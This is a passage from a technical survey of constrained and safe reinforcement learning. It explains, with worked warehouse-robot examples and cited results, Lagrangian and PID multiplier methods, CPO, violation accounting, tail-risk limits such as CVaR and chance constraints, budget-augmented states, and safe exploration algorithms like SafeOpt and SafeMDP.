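| 3 | 140 | 50 − 14 = 36 | 38 − 1.4 = 36.6 | Careful | −0.04 | 124 |

The multiplier has reached about 133, the penalty at which the two policies tie, and nobody had to calculate it. If the company doubles the pay per parcel, the multiplier will rise to about 267 and the limit can stay the same.

But λ doesn't settle. The fast policy scores best again when λ is 124, and λ then repeats a cycle of nine values: 140, 124, 144, 128, 148, 132, 152, 136, 120, and back to 140. The robot uses the fast policy in four rounds out of nine. With a smaller η of 40, λ stays within two points of 133 once it gets there, but the robot still drives fast just as often. λ also takes 17 updates to get there, and the robot is over the limit in every one of those rounds.

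A neural network changes gradually instead of jumping between two finished policies, but its costs also swing. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillations or slow overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks. It also notes that the convergence proofs rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

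The designer could start with a high multiplier and let it fall. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the agent stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. They also doubt that this approach works in general. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply, faster than the multiplier could adjust.

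The right λ grows with the scale of the reward, so a learning rate for λ that suits one scale is too slow or too fast for another. Stooke and colleagues fix this by rescaling the cost's contribution to each update so that it matches the reward's contribution in size. In one task, multiplying or dividing all rewards by ten then left the learning curves nearly identical.

### Limiting the damage of a single update

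Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, so no old value can lag behind. Each update searches for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose action probabilities are close to the current policy's. The closeness requirement defines a *trust region*. CPO measures closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and keeps it at or below a small number δ.

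The trust region is necessary because the agent only has data from its current policy. CPO estimates the cost of a new policy as if it visited the same states as the old one and only chose different actions there. The estimate is good for a small change and gets worse as the policies move apart. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

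ε is the largest average change, up or down, that the new policy's actions make to the expected future cost in any state, compared with the old policy. The bound starts from d at each update, so the excess can't build up over successive updates.

The bound is loose, though. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows an excess of up to 1,400 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is meaningless even when ε is 0.1, because it then allows an excess of 140. With the same δ and γ = 0.9, the factor is about 13.

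The bound also assumes exact solutions and exact averages, which aren't available when training a neural network. CPO solves a simplified version of the problem, then shortens the step until the estimates meet the conditions. If the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. In their experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. In the Safety Gym experiments two years later, which Achiam also worked on, the Lagrangian method held the cost closer to the limit than CPO did. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from CPO's trust-region update.

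### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues kept the Lagrangian method but changed the rule for λ. The standard rule adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. Because the sum takes time to grow and shrink, λ rises late when violations begin and stays high after they end. In their analysis, the policy and multiplier together behave like a weight on a spring, which swings back and forth without enough friction.

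They replaced the rule with a PID controller, the type found in thermostats and cruise controls. It has three terms, for the present, past and predicted error:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running sum of Δ and never goes below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost has fallen. The designer chooses the three weights K.

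Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, with K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. The cost has just risen from 30 to 35, and the running sum is now 50. Then λ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, four times what the integral term gives alone. If the cost then drops to 23, the running sum falls to 48 and λ = −0.2 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.28. The integral term alone would have fallen only from 0.50 to 0.48. The full controller therefore applies a large penalty while the cost is high and rising, and reduces it sharply once the cost is under the limit. It still needs the integral term, because the other two are zero when the cost holds steady at the limit, and the agent needs some penalty to stay there.

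In the analysis, the proportional term damps the oscillation. In the experiments, it removed most of the oscillation, and the derivative term prevented overshoot in a task where the other two terms did not. Raising the learning rate of the old rule also suppressed the oscillation, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The improvement may depend on the task and the tuning. *Saute RL* (2022) compared the PID version with an ordinary Lagrangian method and found no significant difference, even after a lot of tuning.

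An *augmented Lagrangian* gets a similar effect by changing the objective instead of the rule for λ. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, published in June 2026, add a squared term for cost over the limit to a widely used learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization:

L = J − λ(J_C − d) − (β/2) · max(0, J_C − d)²

For a small change of policy, the penalty per unit of cost is now λ + β · max(0, J_C − d). With λ = 100 and β = 1,000, a warehouse robot with 0.10 crashes per episode immediately faces a penalty of 150 per crash, and the extra 50 disappears when the robot returns to the limit. The squared term isn't enough on its own. With λ = 0, the penalty would reach 133 only when the robot was 0.133 crashes per episode over the limit, and bringing that excess close to zero would take an enormous β. A moderate β is enough when λ supplies the steady part of the penalty.

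Ding and colleagues state this as a theorem. When β is above some finite value and the multipliers are close to their final values, the feasible policies where learning on the new objective stops are those that meet the usual conditions for a constrained optimum. The result is local and doesn't cover how learning reaches those policies. In practice they use a small β, equal to the multiplier's learning rate. A walking robot still met its limits on joint position, speed and torque when they made β 20 times larger, but it exceeded some of those limits when β was larger still.

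They also add a multiple of the latest change in cost to each update of λ, which they describe as momentum with a derivative gain. Because successive changes in cost add up to the current cost, the added term has the same effect as Stooke and colleagues' proportional term, apart from the effect of the floor at zero. The added term made the results more consistent across random seeds. They trained both the walking robot and a gear-assembly robot in simulation, and later ran the gear-assembly robot on real hardware, so violations during training put no machine at risk.

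### Violations that cancel

The strongest objection to the Lagrangian method is that its guarantees apply to the average over many updates, so individual policies can still exceed the limit. Over its cycle of nine updates, the warehouse robot averages exactly 0.05 crashes and 43.3 parcels per episode, and no mixture of its two policies delivers more parcels within the limit. But in four of the nine rounds, the robot uses a policy that crashes twice as often as the limit allows.

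There are two ways to add up violations over K episodes, where πₖ is the policy in episode k:

- weak: Σ (J_C(πₖ) − d)
- strong: Σ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

In the weak sum, slack in one episode cancels a violation in another. If the robot updates λ after every episode, the weak sum over 9,000 episodes of the cycle is zero, and the strong sum is 4,000 × 0.05 = 200. Researchers make the same distinction for regret, the reward lost compared with the best feasible policy. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best feasible one, and in a weak sum this extra reward offsets losses in other episodes.

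Efroni and colleagues proved that their methods based on linear programmes limit the strong sums to about √K, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. For the Lagrangian methods, they could prove this only for the weak sums. They suspected that this was a limitation of the methods rather than of their proof, and left open whether anyone could do better. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an agent can break the limit in every second episode and still have zero regret under the weak sums.

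Many older theorems avoid the swings by giving a guarantee for a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that this requires storing every policy, and that the guarantee covers the random draw, not the policy the agent ends up using. In practice people keep the last policy, and whether the warehouse robot's last policy is fast or careful depends on when training stops.

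How much this matters depends on the harm. If crashes only cost money, 450 crashes in 9,000 episodes cost the same in any order, and the weak sum measures the right thing. Ray and colleagues chose average cost over all of training as their safety measure for a similar reason, though they concede that a steady run and one that swings wildly can have the same average. Average cost is a poor measure when the limit protects whoever is nearby in a particular episode. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) observe that a self-driving car can't make up for earlier crashes by driving too cautiously later.

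### A guarantee without cancellation

Müller and colleagues answered the open question with a Lagrangian method whose strong sums provably grow more slowly than the number of episodes. They add two terms to the Lagrangian, both scaled by a small number τ. One rewards the policy for the randomness of its choices (its *entropy*), and the other pulls λ towards zero at each update. With these terms, the problem has a single solution, and the updates approach it instead of circling it.

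The entropy term alone is enough to stop the warehouse robot's cost from swinging. The robot now chooses between its two policies at random, with a bonus of τ = 1 times the entropy of the choice, so it mixes them when their scores are nearly equal instead of switching outright. Starting again from 100 with η = 400, λ rises to 118, 131 and 135 and settles near 136. The expected number of crashes falls from 0.096 to 0.082, 0.060 and 0.052, and then stays at 0.05. The cost is still over the limit throughout this fall.

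Müller and colleagues prove that, for an agent that has to learn the environment as it goes, both strong sums are at most a constant times K^0.93 after K episodes, with high probability. The share of episodes in which the policy exceeds the limit by more than any fixed margin therefore shrinks to zero. By training with a slightly stricter limit, the designer can also make the share of episodes with any violation of the original limit shrink to zero. No earlier efficient Lagrangian method had such a guarantee.

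However, the bound on the average violation shrinks very slowly, as K^−0.07, so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Even with a constant of 1, the bound after a million episodes would be 0.38 crashes per episode over a limit of 0.05. The method did much better in simulation, in small random environments with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The standard method kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran, while the new method's swings died down. Müller and colleagues had to tune the settings by hand to see this, because those in the theorem are too conservative to show a benefit in a reasonable time.

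The theorem covers only tasks with a finite table of states and episodes of fixed length, and it assumes Slater's condition. Its settings depend on the Slater gap, which a designer may not know. It doesn't guarantee that any particular episode is safe. Müller and colleagues argue that no method could guarantee this without further assumptions, because an agent that knows nothing about an action has to try it at least once to learn that it is unsafe.

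Stradi and colleagues later improved the rate to √K, the same as for linear programmes, so four times as many episodes halve the bound per episode. Their multiplier is zero when the policy appears to meet the limit under optimistic estimates, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise. Here L is the number of steps per episode and ρ is the Slater gap, which the designer has to supply. With 100 steps and a gap of 0.04, the nonzero value is 2,525.

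Other researchers concentrate on the final policy. Müller and colleagues' method needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε¹⁰ to bring the final policy within ε of the best return and of the limit. Lu and colleagues prove a rate of about 1/ε^3.5 for their method, so making ε ten times smaller takes roughly 3,000 times as many updates instead of ten billion times as many. But *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) makes clear that such a guarantee covers the policy the agent returns for use, not its behaviour while learning.

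Even the strong sums compare a policy's expected cost with the limit, not the cost of each episode. A policy that crashes once in every twenty episodes meets the warehouse limit of 0.05, and so does one that crashes five times in one episode in every hundred.

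## The case for limiting bad episodes instead of the average

Suppose one robot incurs 1 unit of cost in every episode, while another incurs 100 units in one episode out of every 100 and none in the rest. Both average 1 unit per episode, so both satisfy a limit of 1 on expected cost, even if 100 units in one episode means a fire.

Trained agents show this pattern too. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026), a simulated car was trained using the Lagrangian method with a limit of 25 on its average cost. Its cost averaged 19.2, but it exceeded 25 in 29% of episodes, and the average cost of those episodes was 48. The pattern can appear even without noise. In *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), agents trained with an average limit on a deterministic double pendulum put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others.

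### Four limits, two agents

Write D for the total cost of an episode and b for the budget, the most an episode should cost. Besides the average limit, E[D] ≤ d, designers can choose from three stricter kinds:

- A *chance constraint* limits the probability of going over budget: P(D > b) ≤ α.
- A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) applies to the mean cost of the worst share τ of episodes: CVaR(D) ≤ b.
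- An *every-episode limit* requires D ≤ b with probability 1, or "almost surely".

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a cost above 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Mean of the worst 10% of episodes | 1 | 10 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of the worst episode | 1 | 100 |

The worst 10% of the erratic agent's episodes consist of the 1% with a cost of 100 and another 9% with a cost of zero, so their mean cost is 0.01 × 100/0.10 = 10.

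With a budget of 10 and α = 5%, both agents satisfy the chance constraint. The erratic agent would still satisfy it if its bad episodes had a cost of 10,000, because the constraint limits only how often episodes exceed the budget. With a budget of zero, only the erratic agent satisfies it, since that agent exceeds the budget in 1% of episodes and the steady agent exceeds it in all of them. The erratic agent fails a CVaR limit of 5 on the worst 10% of episodes, and it also fails an every-episode limit with any budget below 100.

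An average limit restricts the tail to some extent. Costs are never negative, so an agent that averages 1 can reach 100 in at most 1% of its episodes. If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the average cost is the probability of failure, so the average limit is already a chance constraint. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note a more general bound: the chance of entering an unsafe state during an episode is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. Chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so some researchers limit the expected number instead, but this can be much too strict. If each unit of cost is one unsafe step, the erratic agent averages one unsafe step per episode but enters an unsafe state in only 1% of episodes.

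*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) calls a policy tail-safe if the mean cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within budget. The simulated car fails this test because its worst 29% of episodes have a mean cost of 48, and the mean for its worst 10% must be at least that high.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An example adapted from Moghimi and Ávila Pires shows why an ordinary policy, which depends only on the current state, has trouble with such limits. An agent can press a button any number of times before it quits. Each press earns one point and adds one unit of cost, and the average cost must not exceed 1. Without discounting, one optimal policy is to toss a coin before each press and quit on tails. This earns one point on average, but half of the episodes end without a press and a quarter have two or more. Pressing once and then quitting earns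 the same average, and the cost never exceeds 1. An ordinary policy can't do this, because the state is the same before and after the press.

The designer can fix this by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at b, and each step's cost reduces it:

z₀ = b, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

The agent can now press when z is at least 1 and quit otherwise. Because costs are never negative, an overspent budget never recovers, so an episode stays within budget exactly when z never falls below zero. The designer can therefore put the limit into the reward for each step and use an ordinary learning algorithm. However, tracking z enlarges the state space. With a budget of 25 whole units, a table of 1,000 states grows to 27,000, because each state needs 26 budget levels and one more for "overspent".

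Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed Lagrangian methods for chance constraints and CVaR limits, and for CVaR they also tracked cost in the state. If costs are discounted, the agent has to divide the remaining budget, z, by the discount factor γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, an unused budget of 25 grows to about 3,800 after 500 steps. Moghimi and Ávila Pires got better results without this discounting, which they attribute partly to the smaller range of values the agent has to learn about.

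### A fixed penalty once the budget is spent

Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, changes the environment but not the learning algorithm. The agent receives its normal reward while z is zero or more. Once z is negative, the agent receives −n on every step, whatever it does.

For any finite n, they prove that the best policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the best achievable values approach those for an infinite penalty. If an optimal policy for the infinite penalty never incurs it, that policy is also optimal under the every-episode limit. In practice n has to be finite, and they acknowledge that even a large n may be a poor approximation in some settings.

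The method was added to three standard algorithms, and each was tested on a pendulum task with a budget of 30 for 500 episodes, 100 from each of five training runs. None went over budget, while some episodes with the Lagrangian methods and CPO did. Still, 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, so they can't confirm that the agent stays within budget with probability 1. In a Safety Gym task, a few episodes did exceed the budget. The agent using the method usually earned as much reward as the Lagrangian agent, but in a few episodes it gave up the task to stay safe, which lowered its average reward.

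On the double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget. The number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, which the authors attributed to numerical problems, since the task's own costs are between 0 and 1 per step. When they kept the penalty but removed the budget from the state, the agent left much of the budget unused and did the task much worse.

The designer can also change the budget after training. An agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could then work with a budget of 40 or 80, and it stayed within budget more reliably than one trained only with a budget of 60.

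With a flat penalty, every action earns the same reward of −n once the agent has exceeded its budget, so the agent has no reason to limit further damage.

### How large the penalty has to be

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), Jiang, Mai and colleagues also add the accumulated cost to the state, but they scale the penalty to the cost. An episode is penalised only if it goes over budget, and the penalty is then λD, where D is the episode's total cost. When the agent exceeds the budget, it immediately receives the penalty for all earlier costs. They also analyse two variants. The table shows the total penalty for an episode of 100 steps, with a budget of 25 and λ = 2.

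| Penalty once over budget | D = 25 | D = 26 | D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ times the total cost | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| λ times the excess over the budget | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| λ times the number of steps | 0 | 200 | 200 |

For the first rule, they prove that the best policy goes over budget with probability at most α if

λ ≥ (R_free − R_safe)/(αb)

R_free is the best expected return when costs are ignored, and R_safe is the best expected return of a policy that never goes over budget. The policy that achieves R_safe incurs no penalty, so the best policy under the penalty must score at least R_safe after penalties. Its expected return before penalties is at most R_free, so its expected penalty is at most R_free − R_safe. Each episode over budget has a penalty of more than λb, so the chance of such an episode is at most (R_free − R_safe)/(λb).

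If R_free = 50, R_safe = 30 and b = 25, a λ of at least 16 is sufficient for α = 5%, and every episode over budget then loses more than 400 points. For α = 1%, the sufficient λ rises to 80 and the loss exceeds 2,000 points, 40 times the best possible return. A smaller λ may also be enough. But no finite λ brings the bound to zero, and if every policy sometimes goes over budget, R_safe doesn't exist and the theorem doesn't apply.

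A similar theorem gives a threshold for λ that keeps the average cost within b. This threshold can be infinite because its denominator contains the gap between b and the highest average cost that within-budget episodes can contribute. The gap is zero if some policy can incur a cost of exactly b in every episode.

The two variants correspond more closely to particular limits. With a flat penalty per bad episode, the best policy is also optimal under a chance constraint at some α. With a penalty on the excess, it is also optimal under some limit β on the expected excess, E[max(0, D − b)]. Jiang and colleagues call this second limit a CVaR constraint. Expected excess differs from CVaR, but limiting it to β keeps CVaR, the mean of the worst share τ of episodes, at or below b + β/τ. With b = 25, β = 0.5 and τ = 10%, the bound is 30.

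In both cases the designer chooses λ but cannot directly choose the α or β that results. The algorithms therefore start with a high λ and cut it by 5% whenever no recent episode has reached the budget. According to the paper, the starting value and minimum of λ may need tuning for each environment.

### Learning the whole distribution of costs

Suppose an agent has 5 units of budget left and is considering an action that leads to no further cost with probability 80% and a further cost of 15 units with probability 20%. The average future cost is 3, which is within the budget, but the expected excess over the budget is 0.2 × (15 − 5) = 2. The agent can't calculate this excess from the average alone, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires have their agent learn the distribution of future cost, as 100 quantiles, separately from the reward. It maximises return subject to an expected excess of zero, with a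 multiplier that the algorithm adjusts for each starting budget. During training, each episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30.

They tested it on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks based on Safety Gym. It matched or beat seven existing methods in all six speed-limit tasks and clearly beat them in all sixteen navigation tasks. The table gives results, with a budget of 25, for a navigation task in which a car drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards.

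| Version of the agent | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess limit, random budgets in training | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess limit, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average limit, random budgets in training | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average limit, no budget in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

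Compared with the plain Lagrangian version in the last row, the main method goes over budget in a third as many episodes and earns 9% less reward. The version trained for a single budget almost never goes over and earns 18% less.

An expected excess of zero is mathematically the same as keeping every episode within the limit, and the trained agent didn't achieve it. The agent exceeded the limit in 9.4% of episodes, by an average of 6.4 units in those episodes, which gives an expected excess of 0.6, compared with 6.7 for the plain version. The paper gives no guarantee for the learning algorithm and names the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation.

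Much of the big lead over older methods also comes from better learning methods. Sauté RL scored 9.6 on this task and a standard Lagrangian method scored 14.8, both at an average cost of about 23. The plain version in the last row has no budget in its state and only an average limit, yet it scored 36.7. The benchmark favors the highest return with an average cost below 25, and by that rule the plain version beats the main method here. However, its average cost was above 25 in 11 of the 16 navigation tasks.

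### Too few bad episodes to learn from

A designer who limits bad episodes has to estimate something that rarely happens. In a run of 100 episodes, the erratic agent has a 37% chance of having no bad episodes. A tester needs about 300 clean episodes to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The worst 1% of 100 episodes is a single episode. Sootla and colleagues tried limiting the CVaR of the worst 1% as a substitute for a limit on every episode. This method failed on a robot-arm task. In Safety Gym it was fairly competitive with Sauté RL, but many episodes still went over budget.

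Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, measure regret by CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction τ of episodes. They prove that this regret grows at least as fast as √(SAK/τ) in the hardest tasks with S states, A actions and K episodes. Reaching the same average regret therefore takes ten times as many episodes for the worst 1% as for the worst 10%.

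An agent can also apply CVaR at each step, which is called iterated CVaR. If an accident requires independent failures at two successive steps, each with a 1% chance, its true chance is 1 in 10,000. With τ = 10%, CVaR over the whole episode can weight the accident as if its chance were 1 in 1,000, and iterated CVaR as if it were 1 in 100. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) gives an algorithm for the iterated version, and the number of samples it needs grows as 1/τ². *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves a lower bound for CVaR that also grows as 1/τ², so making τ ten times smaller can require a hundred times as many samples.

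Deng and colleagues show that to guard against the worst possible outcome, an agent needs roughly 1/p samples of each action in each state, where p is the smallest nonzero probability of any transition. For a one-in-a-million hazard, that is about a million samples of each action in each state. Their agent draws these samples from a simulator.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm designed to learn more from the few bad episodes available. It fits a statistical model of extreme values to the tail of the cost distribution and replays rare, severe samples more often during training. The algorithm had fewer violations in training than the methods it was compared with, but a model of the tail still has to extrapolate to accidents worse than any in the data.

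### When a strict limit leaves little to do

The careful warehouse robot crashes in about one episode in a hundred. A limit of zero crashes in every episode rules out that robot and leaves only the parked one. Sootla and colleagues accept that such a limit is too restrictive for some applications, and Wachi and colleagues note that stricter limits usually mean lower reward.

The size of the drop in return depends on the task. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires cut the budget from 25 to 0, return in a circling task fell only slightly, from 51.4 to 50.8, while return for the car in the table fell from 33.3 to 26.2. In a task where a car has to press the right buttons, return fell from 6.4 to 0.1. The average cost in that task was still 2.7, so the agent lost nearly all its reward without meeting the budget.

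The drawback of a looser budget is that the agent may treat it as an allowance. In the speed-limit tasks, the robots tended to run too fast until they had used up the budget and then slow down. With a budget of 25, the four-legged robot went over in 40% of episodes under the excess limit and in 26% under the plain average limit. But its episodes over budget averaged 27.6 under the excess limit and 42.3 under the average limit, so the expected excess was about 1 unit instead of 4.4. The agent trained with the average limit would therefore do better under a chance constraint but worse under a limit on the excess.

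None of these methods prevents overspending during training.

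## The case for staying safe throughout training

A robot that learns on the warehouse floor damages real shelves while the multiplier on its safety penalty is still increasing. Some researchers conclude that every policy the agent runs must stay within the safety limit, starting from the first episode.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish two ways of training. If the designer has an accurate simulator or plenty of recorded data, the agent's failures during training are harmless, and only its final policy has to be safe. An agent that learns while it works in the real world can do harm when it fails, so they require all its intermediate policies to be safe as well.

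As Müller and colleagues argued, an agent with no prior knowledge can't stay safe throughout training. The designer therefore has to supply a few states or a whole policy known to be safe, and the agent explores outwards from there.

### Growing a safe region

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies a problem with options but no states. For example, a doctor chooses among patterns of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury. Some patterns help and some hurt, and the doctor can only learn which by using them. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, tries one option at a time and gets a noisy measurement of its value. It looks for the best option without trying any whose true value is below a safety threshold.

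SafeOpt needs a *seed set* of options known to be safe. It also needs a smoothness assumption: the value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two options. Finally, it needs a confidence interval for each option's value. The intervals come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of untried options from measurements of similar ones and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. A new option x′ counts as safe if some option x in the current safe set satisfies

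(lower bound for x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ threshold

The same rule works when safety is measured separately from reward. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a swaying stack of parcels, and a sensor records how close the stack came to tipping over, in degrees. This margin must be at least 10 degrees. The designer knows that 1.0 m/s is safe, and that the margin changes by at most 5 degrees for each 0.1 m/s change in speed. The table shows the expansion towards higher speeds.

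| Speed measured | Confidence interval for the margin | Fastest speed certified | Fastest speed if the upper bound is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24 to 34 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0, after more runs | 28 to 32 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 | 20 to 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 to 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the lower bound of 24 leaves 14 degrees at 1.2 m/s, which is enough, but only 9 at 1.3 m/s. The upper bound of 34 would leave 14 degrees even at 1.4 m/s, so measuring 1.0 m/s again is worthwhile. Sui and colleagues call an option an *expander* if it would certify a new option as safe were its true value equal to its upper bound. SafeOpt always measures the most uncertain option among the expanders and those that could still be the best. At 1.5 m/s, even the upper bound leaves only 9.5 degrees at the next speed, so the expansion stops.

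With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option, and after enough measurements it finds an option within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The theorem's bound on the number of measurements grows at least as fast as 1/ε² and increases with the size of the reachable set.

The proof needs intervals so wide that they would rarely certify anything. For a failure probability of 5%, they extend more than 360 standard deviations to either side after 100 measurements, even if the term for how much the data can reveal is only 1. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that earlier researchers found a fixed width sufficient in practice, and they let the width shrink to 1.45 standard deviations in some of their own tests. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover intervals that narrow.

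### Getting there and getting back

The parcel robot can switch directly to any certified speed, but a rover on a hillside has to drive over the ground in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, uses the same smoothness rule to decide which states are above the threshold. It then checks that the agent can reach each new state from the safe region and return through safe states. This excludes a level hilltop surrounded by cliffs, because the rover couldn't reach it, and a crater floor with walls too steep to climb, because the rover couldn't get back out.

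The return test is stricter than viability. In the toy spaceship example, state 3 is viable, but the agent cannot return from it to states 1 and 2, so SafeMDP would never move there, whatever the reward.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state. They assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about how safe each state is, for example because it doesn't know how steep the ground is there. They demonstrate the method with a simulated rover on digital terrain models.

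A real rover can also skid, so Shinde and colleagues keep the unknown safety function but let actions have random outcomes with known probabilities. A state passes their return test if some sequence of actions is certain to bring the agent back eventually, without any risk of leaving the safe states on the way. The agent may attempt a move only if every state it could end up in passes this test. Their Safe Stochastic Explorer heads for a goal instead of mapping the whole region. It looks for promising states near the goal that may be safe but aren't yet certified, and takes measurements at certified states close enough to determine whether they are safe.

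In 80 trials across eight simulated environments with craters or similar hazards, the robot reached the goal every time without violating the safety threshold, even though it moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise moved diagonally to one side or the other. With 80 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. The comparison method ignored the randomness in the robot's movement when it built its safe region, although it could check its next intended state and replan. It reached the goal in 35% of trials and violated the threshold in 65%.

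The results were weaker in continuous spaces, where Shinde and colleagues dropped the return test and the robot could get stuck. Their method reached the goal in 70% of 425 runs and violated the threshold in 7%, compared with 42% and 50% for the older method. They attribute their method's violations and failed attempts mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings.

They also had a simulated arm push its way past containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. In 55 trials, the arm succeeded in 82% and tipped a container too far in 4%. When they set the algorithm to assume slightly more randomness, no container tipped too far, and the success rate fell to 76%. A real arm then got past Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam, in an easy arrangement and a hard one, and kept all of them within the tipping limit.

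### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

Yang and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows the transitions. Their *uncertain model* gives, for each state and action, a set of possible next states that must include the true one. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can always continue safely, whichever of the possible next states occurs. A more precise model allows a larger zone, and a larger zone gives the agent more data to improve the model. Their framework, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps:

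1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Collect data throughout the zone and use it to remove next states that are no longer possible, including for actions outside the zone.

The agent again relies on smoothness to rule out next states for actions it has never tried. Suppose two actions that differ by 1 unit lead to positions at most 2 units apart. The robot has tried one action and arrived at position 5. For an untried action 1 unit away, the model lists positions 0 to 9, and smoothness narrows these to 3 to 7. If positions 8 and above are dangerous, and the robot can continue safely from anywhere between 3 and 7, it adds the untried action to the safe zone.

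Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise. The process stops at an *equilibrium*, where the zone is the largest one the model allows and data from the zone can't improve the model further. Finding the most precise model is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm removes only the next states that a simpler test can rule out, and it may stop earlier than the ideal version would.

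The tests of SEE used three small simulated systems with no randomness. After 8 rounds, SEE reached the entire true safe zone of a double integrator, which behaves like a block pushed along a line. It reached 96% of the safe zone for a unicycle steering around an obstacle and 52% for a pendulum. There were no violations, but the proof already guaranteed this because the initial models contained the true dynamics by construction. The framework also assumes that the agent can start an episode in any state, which a robot on a hillside can't do.

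### Keeping every policy within an average limit

The methods described so far prohibit unsafe states. In a constrained Markov decision process, staying safe throughout training means that every policy the agent runs must keep expected cost within the limit.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, replace Efroni and colleagues' optimism about costs with pessimism, but stay optimistic about rewards. Let N be the number of times the agent has taken an action in a state at a given step of the episode. The estimates are

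- reward: average observed reward + a bonus proportional to 1/√N
- cost: average observed cost + a surcharge proportional to 1/√N

The bonus draws the agent towards unfamiliar actions, and the surcharge restricts how often it may take them. The designer must supply a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and state that cost. For the warehouse robot, this could be the careful policy, with 0.01 crashes per episode against a limit of 0.05. The agent runs the careful policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost drops below 0.03, halfway between 0.01 and 0.05. From then on, it uses a linear programme to pick the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost of at most 0.05.

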